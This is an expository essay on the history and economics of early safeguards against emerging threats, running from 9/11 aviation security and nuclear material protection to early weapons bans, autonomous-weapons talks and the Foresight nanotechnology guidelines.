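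In fairness to these officials, Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reports. He also admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it at once. The 9/11 Commission made a more telling criticism: American intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks after Pearl Harbor, but nobody applied it to hijacked aircraft. The method was to imagine how an enemy might attack, work out which signs would reveal the plan, look for those signs, and prepare defences. An analyst who used it would soon have noticed that the plotters needed somebody who could fly a large jet. In July and August 2001 the FBI had reports of suspicious flight students in Arizona and Minnesota, but the people running the warning system were not looking for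 such reports.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that it is "hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor". This difficulty explains why neither President Clinton nor President Bush invaded Afghanistan before the attacks, but it is a weaker excuse for neglecting cheap precautions. The commission listed several that a serious review could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists and new instructions for crews.

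### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The FAA required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to more than 6,000 aircraft by April 2003, nineteen months after the attacks. The government also greatly expanded the air marshal service, which puts armed officers on flights. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, asked what each measure cost for every life it could be expected to save:

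cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × yearly deaths without the measure)

They assumed that without new security there would be an attack like the one in 2001 every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year. They guessed that better intelligence and airport screening removed half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, at 16.67% each. But marshals were on perhaps a tenth of flights, so their share falls to 1.67%.

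| | Reinforced doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved each year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually accept a safety measure that costs no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved, a standard that the doors meet and the marshals don't. The shares of the risk that each measure removes are guesses, but the result holds even if they change a lot. The doors would still meet the standard if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. Marshals would still cost $30 million per life saved if they were the only measure that worked and stopped every hijacking on the flights they were on. The calculation leaves out destroyed buildings and lost business, and including them would make both measures look better. A later book by the same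 researchers, which the Mershon Center at Ohio State University summarises, estimates that marshals remove even less of the risk, 0.2%, and cost more than $1 billion a year.

The same formula shows whether fitting the doors in 1999 would have made sense. If the FAA had expected such an attack once a century instead of once a decade, expected deaths would have fallen to 30 a year. The doors would have prevented 5 of them, and the cost per life saved would have risen to $8 million, which is still acceptable. If it had expected an attack once in a thousand years, the cost would have been $80 million per life, which is too much. So the FAA could have justified the doors without believing that an attack was close, although it would have had to take the possibility more seriously than its analysts did.

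Cockpit doors alone might not have been enough in 2001. Airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers and land the aircraft, and a pilot following that advice might have opened the door. An early safeguard would also have required new training based on the scenario that the FAA thought unlikely.

### Locking up weapons material

A locked store protects against thieves whatever their motive or plan, so the people who build it need much less foresight. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across four new states. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to help pay to secure and dismantle them, with up to $400 million from the defence budget in the first year.

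The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the American agency in charge, shows that by May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 of an initial 13,300 warheads, destroyed 926 long-range missiles and improved security at 24 weapons stores. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) adds that the programme found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills. The United States and Russia also turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads into fuel for power stations. That was enough uranium for 20,000 bombs at 25 kg each.

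Nobody knows how many thefts this prevented, because prevented thefts leave no record. But the timing mattered. Russia was poor and willing to accept help in the 1990s. In October 2012 it refused to renew the agreement, and cooperation inside Russia stopped after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The technology for guarding uranium had hardly changed in those twenty years, but the chance to do it with American money and inspectors ended for political reasons.

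Guarding stockpiles does not stop a company from selling equipment to the wrong customer. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to use its own laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A Security Council resolution can bind all UN members at once, without the slow ratification that a treaty of the kind Wilson wanted would need, but it cannot supply customs officers or trained inspectors.

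By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report on what they were doing to implement the resolution, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), but a report doesn't prove that the controls work. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The committee that oversees the resolution had filled six of its nine expert posts. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. In 2025, twenty-one years after the resolution passed, the committee's chairman told the United Nations Security Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task".

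In 2009 President Obama called for governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Between 2010 and 2016, he and more than 50 other leaders met at four nuclear security summits, and each leader was expected to arrive with something to announce. According to The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), countries removed or diluted the bomb material at more than 50 sites in 30 countries. In a speech in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), Obama put the total at more than 3.8 tons, enough for 150 weapons. Ukraine sent away its last highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, in 2012, so none was left there when Russia seized part of its territory two years later.

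These 3.8 tons are less than 0.2% of the roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material in the world. The percentage understates what the summits achieved, because uranium is easier to steal from a lightly guarded research reactor than from a military base. But the summits did very little about the 83% of the world's stock that was in military hands and outside international security mechanisms, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016). Russia, which has the largest stock, did not attend the last summit.

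Some of the progress has since reversed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which scores countries on how well they guard nuclear material, first reported worsening conditions in *Nuclear Security Conditions are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* (2023). Its next index (NTI, 2026) found that the countries with the most responsibility for nuclear security were retreating as the risks grew. The South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) reported that the American score fell from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest drop NTI has ever recorded, mainly because the White House had weakened the independence of the nuclear regulator. Russia, whose score fell to 47, has produced about 4,000 kg of additional weapons-usable material since 2023, more than the summits removed in total.

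### What Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters achieved

The case for these precautions assumes that somebody would use the material. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, tried to do so. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes a group with about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars for weapons. About a dozen people close to the leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks. Many of the followers who worked in the weapons plants probably didn't know what they were making.

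In 1990 and again in 1993, the cult tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed no one, and the authorities did not notice the first ones. The cult's scientists lacked the necessary practical experience, and its leaders kept losing patience and moving on to something else. The cult had more success with chemicals. The death toll from the subway attack eventually rose to thirteen, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

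The police had several chances to stop the cult before its 1995 subway attack. Years earlier, cult members had murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the attack. The police knew nothing about the weapons in 1990, but when they arrested three leaders for land fraud that year, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. This seems to have set the programme back until 1992. Ordinary law enforcement was an effective early safeguard in that case, and Bleek suggests that responding firmly to a group's smaller crimes may prevent larger ones.

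The anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, although the sender had nothing like Aum's money or manpower. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove that he sent the letters. If the FBI was right, a single insider with training and access did more harm with a biological weapon than a rich organisation that lacked them. This supports checks on the people who handle dangerous agents, such as the background screening and laboratory registration that Congress introduced in the months after the letters.

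### Why a quiet record says little about the worst case

Experts have often been too pessimistic about terrorists' use of weapons of mass destruction. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions by senior American figures of a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Decades later, terrorists have not carried out an attack on the scale they feared. This is good evidence against the view that such an attack was nearly certain, but it does not rule out a fairly high risk. If the chance had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 60% chance of 25 years without an attack (0.98²⁵). Even at 11% a year, that chance would have been about 5%.

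Sandberg notes that deaths from biological attacks and outbreaks seem to follow a power law, in which most events kill few people and a few kill a great many. Under a power law, the next event can be many times worse than everything before it, whereas the heights of a hundred adults give a good idea of the tallest person anyone will ever meet.

Suppose that attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Out of 1,000 attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 100 kill at least 100, ten kill at least 1,000 and one kills at least 10,000. The 900 attacks that kill fewer than 100 people each then kill about 23,000 people in total, as do the nine that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 each. Someone who has seen only 50 of these attacks has a 60% chance of having seen none that killed at least 1,000 people, in which case they will badly underestimate the average death toll.

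Stewart and Mueller report that the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about as many people in one day as all international terrorism did from 1988 to 2000. Even Clarke, who wrote to his superiors a week earlier to press for action, had asked them to imagine hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands.

A power law fitted to past events must stop holding somewhere, since an attack cannot kill more people than there are, and the largest events are too few to show where. Aum's failures also suggest that a group able to kill ten people could not necessarily kill ten million with more effort. Stewart and Mueller point out that the attacks of 2001 may remain an aberration, because their success depended on a surprise that nobody can repeat. The distribution is a good reason not to treat a low death toll as reassurance, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely the worst case is.

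### Do warnings give attackers ideas?

Anyone who argues publicly for early safeguards has to describe the danger, and the description may reach people who want to cause harm. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The best-known evidence is an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later succeeded bin Laden. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled.

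Asahara drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of warning. After his followers failed repeatedly, he decided that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government did this deliberately. Neither man's programme led to a successful biological attack, so these warnings probably did little harm, but al-Zawahiri's memo shows that such warnings can be dangerous. A more capable group might have made better use of the suggestion.

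Secrecy also has drawbacks, as the summer of 2001 showed. On 5 July, Clarke and the CIA briefed officials from the domestic agencies on the threat. According to the 9/11 Commission, those who attended remembered being told not to pass the information on, and the immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to field offices but never received one. On the morning of the attacks, the passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes. They fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field instead of reaching its target. Once people knew that hijackers might intend to die, the plan became very hard to repeat.

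How much to publish therefore depends on who can use the information. Passengers can resist a hijacker, so it helps to warn them. Very few people can do anything useful with the details of how to make a germ more dangerous, and those few can learn them in private. Advocates of safeguards can usually describe the protection they want without explaining how to carry out an attack. They should also avoid saying that an attack would be easy, and Aum's experience suggests that it was not easy in the 1990s.

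### The cost of overreaction

John Mueller mainly objects to the effect of fear on public spending. By 2008 the United States had spent about $300 billion more on homeland security than it would have without the attacks. Stewart and Mueller estimate that this spending cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart argue that people die when officials let emotion overwhelm analysis. For example, if other safety measures save a life for $10 million, the $900 million spent on air marshals each year could save 90 people instead of five.

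Some safeguards also create hazards. By the time Stewart and Mueller wrote, air marshals had made 59 arrests, none for terrorism, and had shot dead an unarmed and apparently disturbed passenger in Florida. In 2015 a Germanwings pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside, killing 150 people. The captain could not get back in because the airline had fitted a reinforced door to keep terrorists out, a safeguard that easily passes the cost test.

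The response to the anthrax letters may be the most worrying example. Congress spent heavily on biological defence, including $5.6 billion in 2004 for vaccines and treatments, and universities and agencies built research laboratories. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of registered high-security laboratories working with the most dangerous agents grew from about 400 in 2004 to nearly 1,400 in 2008. No single agency was responsible for deciding how many were needed. The FBI blamed the letters on a laboratory insider, yet the response greatly increased the number of people with that kind of access. In 2015 the army discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly mailed live anthrax to other laboratories for years, although nobody fell ill.

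Defenders of the spending can reply that some of this research also helps against natural disease, and that a calculation based on past deaths undervalues protection against a much larger attack. Both arguments support spending on vaccines, but they offer little support for spending on air marshals, who could not stop a pandemic.

A better reply is that most of this waste came after an attack, when politicians were frightened and had to be seen to act. This supports choosing safeguards earlier, while people are calm enough to compare spending $40 million on doors with spending $900 million on marshals. Unfortunately, that is also when the $40 million is hardest to get. Nunn and Lugar secured money for safeguards in 1991 because the collapse of a nuclear superpower frightened Congress before anyone had been hurt. Without such a fright, the most practical course may be to prepare designs and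 cost estimates in quiet times, so that officials have better options than marshals when money becomes available.

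## Have weapons been banned before anyone used them?

Governments have occasionally given up a weapon before it had hurt anyone. The seven agreements in the table are the closest examples, although two of them fit poorly. Japan had used biological weapons decades before the convention that outlaws them. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to lengthen the rainy season and flood enemy supply routes.

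| Agreement | The weapon at the time | What it forbids | How members check | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Crude; better airships expected soon | Dropping projectiles from balloons, for five years | No formal checks | No; it lapsed, and bombing from aircraft began in 1911 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No weapons there | All military use of Antarctica | Members may inspect each other's bases | Yes |
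| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons mature, none in orbit | Weapons of mass destruction in space; any weapon on the Moon | Visits to Moon bases; own tracking | Yes, so far |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons mature, none on the seabed | Weapons of mass destruction more than 12 miles from the coast | Own observation | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Tested, stockpiled and used | Developing, making or storing the weapons | No inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
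| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Mostly speculative | Hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Complaints to the Security Council | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Close to production | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | No formal checks | Yes |

### Balloons and gas

The delegates who met at The Hague in 1899 feared machines that could fly over the battle lines and bomb undefended towns. They banned bombing from balloons for only five years because they expected more accurate airships and did not want to give those up in advance. The ban had expired by their next conference, in 1907, so governments had to decide again just as aircraft were becoming useful. The conference renewed the ban, but too few of the great powers ratified the renewal for it to matter. The conference also prohibited attacks on undefended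 towns by any means, and in 1939 Germany justified bombing Warsaw by saying that the city was defended.

The 1899 conference also outlawed projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The delegates had foreseen the danger, but their rule addressed only one way of delivering the gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and their government argued that the rule covered only projectiles.

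*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) concludes that early bans work better when they target what a weapon is meant to do, because nobody can predict the technical details. The 1868 declaration against explosive bullets, which covers projectiles under 400 grams, supports this conclusion. Armies now routinely violate its wording, since many of their tracer rounds and small grenades weigh less than that, but they do not commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a body.

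### Places without weapons

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed kept existing weapons out of new places, so governments gave up little. Governments could easily accept inspection in Antarctica, where they had little to hide.

A seabed ban was harder to negotiate because the Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the whole seabed and open every installation to inspectors. The United States refused because it had surveillance sensors there that it considered essential to its defence. It argued that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and elaborate to conceal. The two governments settled on a narrower ban that each would verify for itself. Both already had missile submarines, which were much harder to find than fixed launchers, so neither had much use for launchers on the seabed.

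The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may face a harder test. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

### The secret Soviet biological programme

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his government saw little use for them on the battlefield. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them for every member but provided no inspectors. A government that suspected the Soviet Union of cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

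The Soviet government was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little inside knowledge of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

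Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention among the most successful weapons bans ever. That seems generous, because the Soviet Union, the government that most wanted the weapons, broke the treaty for about twenty years. The treaty did restrain the United States, but the United States had already decided that the weapons were not worth having.

### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is the best precedent for banning a weapon early. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum that draws on the negotiating records, credits Sweden, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups with pressing for it. The Red Cross held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 both the United States and China were developing lasers to damage eyesight. The Red Cross warned that these weapons would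 cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that large-scale exports were about to begin. It also ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

Governments had selfish reasons to agree to a ban on blinding lasers. A light, cheap weapon would soon reach terrorists and repressive regimes, and the Red Cross experts thought rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Their armies would be safer if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did.

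States also gave up very little by accepting the ban. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. The United States had insisted on keeping lasers for aiming, measuring distance and disabling optical equipment, and a soldier may lawfully use one of these even if it blinds someone by accident. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out the odd result that an army may not use a laser to blind an enemy deliberately, even though it may use one to burn him to death.

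Human Rights Watch proposed the protocol banning permanently blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agrees that it is the most successful ban on a new weapon, since no state has ever used these lasers in war. But she drew on her own historical study and one by another lawyer, Sean Watts, to list twelve conditions that favour a ban, and found that the lasers met most of them. Their effects were well understood, the rule was narrow, and armies could often get the same result with "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily.

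Crootof thought autonomous weapons clearly met only one of the twelve conditions, an active public campaign. Armies already used some of these weapons, which could react faster than any human and work where no human could survive. There was no agreed definition, and violations would be hard to detect. Human Rights Watch had acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, but argued that a ban on autonomous weapons was more urgent because they were revolutionary. Crootof's argument is stronger, because a weapon's power, though a good reason to want a ban, is also the main reason governments refuse one. She thought governments might still regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, and proposed a general convention to which they could add specific rules later.

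### What successful agreements have in common

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) uses the history of weapons law to identify six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon. States resist limits on weapons that are effective or already in wide use. Weapons that cause wounds army doctors cannot treat, or that have a bad public reputation, are easier to restrict. The record is mixed for new weapons. Powerful countries have tried to restrict weapons that threaten to upset the balance of power, but have rarely succeeded.

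Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and compared 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rated each attempt by whether it restrained states' behavior. In their account, an agreement needs to be desirable, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. It also needs to be feasible, which depends on clear rules, the ability to obey them, a way to check that others are obeying, and there being only a few countries whose consent is essential.

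A complete ban usually worked better than a rule about how to use a weapon. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, where each expected retaliation and little advantage. Both also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but they allowed attacks on military targets, which were often in or near cities, and their bombers were very inaccurate. In August 1940 German crews lost their way and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. Both sides could recognise any use of gas as a breach, but sparing civilians depended on where each bomb fell.

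Whether an agreement was legally binding made almost no difference. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation matters much more, and that a weapon's newness can make a ban easier or harder. No officer's career depends on a weapon the army has not yet adopted. But generals may refuse to give up a weapon whose value they cannot yet judge, and the public may not understand how horrific it is until somebody uses it.

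The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cannot show how states would have behaved without an agreement. Japan's near-abandonment of firearms for 250 years counts as a success, but Japan was at peace for almost all of that time.

### Why inspection can make a ban impossible

Apart from nuclear treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms agreements since 1945 that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The count leaves out the right to visit Antarctic bases. Coe and Vaynman (2019) suggest in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such agreements are rare because inspectors who see enough to prove that a country is not cheating may also see how to attack it.

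Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose an agreement saves the two states 10 units between them. Cheating costs the first state 1 and has a 10% chance of success, which would leave it 60 better off than an open arms race. Its expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If the cheating succeeds or the other state detects it, the agreement ends and the cheat loses its share of the savings. So the first state keeps its word only if:

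chance that the agreement ends × its share of the savings ≥ 5

If spies and satellites detect an unsuccessful attempt 20% of the time, the chance that cheating ends the agreement is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Even if the first state received all 10 units, its expected loss from cheating would be only 2.8, too little to deter it. If inspectors raise detection to 60%, the chance becomes 0.64, and a share of about 7.8 is enough to deter the first state. That leaves 2.2 for the other state. If the inspectors' findings would raise the value of an attack by more than 2.2, the other state does better by attacking, and no division of the savings can keep both sides in the agreement.

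Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three sets of negotiations. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it no longer had forbidden weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. The superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and the same fear of exposure had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. In 2001, the United States similarly rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing partly that visits could expose trade secrets and defensive research.

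*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology is not integrated into everything else a country does. This is a reason to act early, because inspectors who visit a site with only one new weapon learn less about the rest of the army. Acting early helps much less in biology, where a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

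### Do governments ban only what they do not want?

If governments give up only the weapons they have no use for, the successful early bans are little evidence of whether a treaty can restrain a useful one. Some evidence comes from what happened when weapons became more valuable. Governments let the balloon ban lapse as aircraft improved. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons and broke the convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was not an early ban, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving it because they wanted mines for their own defence. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus.

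There is some evidence that governments will give up even useful weapons. The United States and China had spent money on blinding lasers before they accepted the ban. Gas is useful even against soldiers with masks, because a mask makes it hard to see, breathe and shoot, yet most armies have not used gas since 1918. A government's demand for a weapon can also change over time, so a ban made before any army has trained with the weapon may stop that demand from growing.

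A failed ban can also help later negotiators. The 1899 rule on gas preceded a broader ban in 1925, and the early rules on bombing towns preceded the protections for civilians that states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. But those protections came only after two world wars, so any benefit from acting early was very slow to arrive. No government gave up a weapon it expected to be decisive because of any of the seven agreements in the table.

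### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are much closer to that description. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what such a weapon will hit, or when, once it is on. States began discussing these weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they had added the laser protocol.

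Autonomous weapons have never had a line as clear as "no gas". In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote that armies were already using autonomous ones. The disagreement was largely about definitions. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a broad definition includes missiles that home in on radar and automatic systems that defend a single site against incoming fire. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts judged that states were unlikely to agree to specific rules soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be.

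Autonomous weapons have since reached the battlefield. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and two other groups, warned that these weapons were no longer hypothetical and urged governments to act before armies came to depend on them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy for its cause.

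On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the text says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

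The blinding laser protocol took six years from the first Red Cross meeting. The talks on autonomous weapons have taken more than twice as long without producing a rule, and armies now have more to give up than they did in 2013. Delay has probably made a ban harder to achieve, but Crootof's and Watts's judgements suggest that one was never very likely.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. A drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that doesn't, and a government could change the software after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could ban something visible instead, such as all small armed drones. Armies that rely on such drones every day are unlikely to accept that ban.

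Campaigners could take the issue outside the convention, as they did with mines. Only 14 states supported a mine ban at the convention's 1995 conference, but 122 signed a separate treaty two years later. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still had some influence on the United States, which pledged in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. However, it agreed to send some to Ukraine in 2024.

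## What became of the early safeguards for nanotechnology?

In 1999, a group of engineers and others wrote safety rules for molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that nobody has developed yet. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at a later stage, when armies already had early versions of them.

### Drexler's warning and Joy's

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build products by moving reactive molecules into position. A single assembler would be almost useless, because a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At a million atoms a second, roughly the speed Drexler later suggested, one machine would take 1.6 billion years to build that gram. Finishing in a day would take about 580 billion machines. If assemblers could copy themselves, 40 doublings would turn one into more than enough. The ability to copy themselves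 would make assemblers practical, but also dangerous. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. He suggested building protective machines that would work like an immune system, and he co-founded the Foresight Institute so that people would have sound ideas about the technology before it arrived.

Bill Joy read Drexler's book in the 1980s and enjoyed it. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, and he stopped worrying until the summer of 1999, when one of them told him that electronic parts made of single molecules had become practical. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". He now considered Drexler's safeguards naive. A protective shield might malfunction and attack the living world, as an immune system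 sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that checking on commercial laboratories would be much harder.

His forecast was wrong, and its reasoning was weak, because a molecule that can act as a switch cannot build anything. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) opposed relinquishment because he thought the technologies were inevitable, and argued instead for ethical guidelines and oversight. The Foresight Institute was already writing such guidelines.

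### The Foresight guidelines

About a dozen people, including Drexler, drafted the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The Foresight Institute published a version in June 2000. Its central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and designers were to ensure this in several ways at once.

| Design rule | What it would do |
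|---|---|
| Make the machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature | An escaped machine runs out of supplies |
| Broadcast the copying instructions from outside | A machine out of range cannot copy itself |
| Encrypt any blueprint the machine carries | A copying error scrambles the whole blueprint |
| Program an end date | An escaped machine stops working |
| Keep an audit trail | Investigators can trace the copies |

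The encryption rule was meant to prevent evolution. A living cell often still works after one copying error in its genes, so natural selection can act on the change, but one wrong digit in a suitably encrypted blueprint would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense.

The drafters wanted companies to adopt the rules voluntarily. Insurers could offer discounts to firms that certified their compliance, and firms that refused would, if possible, lose access to the technology and its markets. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested making insurance a requirement. The drafters did not endorse a treaty because they feared that only law-abiding countries would obey it, and that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. This worry is reasonable, but it applies even more strongly to voluntary guidelines, which a rogue developer can ignore without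 breaking any law.

Joy had written that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast. Two months later, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) said that the technology's full development was decades away, which left time for open discussion. Zyvex, two of whose scientists had helped write the guidelines, was the first company to support them. Its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but thought people could relax them later.

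The guidelines also had some influence in Congress. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption, in wording that drew on the guidelines. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law asked only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. They seem to have been too pessimistic, because the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a workshop on standards and guidelines for responsible development, although the report is a study and does not set rules.

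Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) turned the rules into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Foresight had also begun working through the international committees that set technical standards. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* calls their pace "glacial" because they had not agreed on a definition of nanotechnology after three years.

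### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought there was nothing to guard against. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

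*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the dispute that followed. Drexler answered that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley had criticized, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, already bring whole molecules together without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel or silicon. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in exactly the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few products could be made reliably this way.

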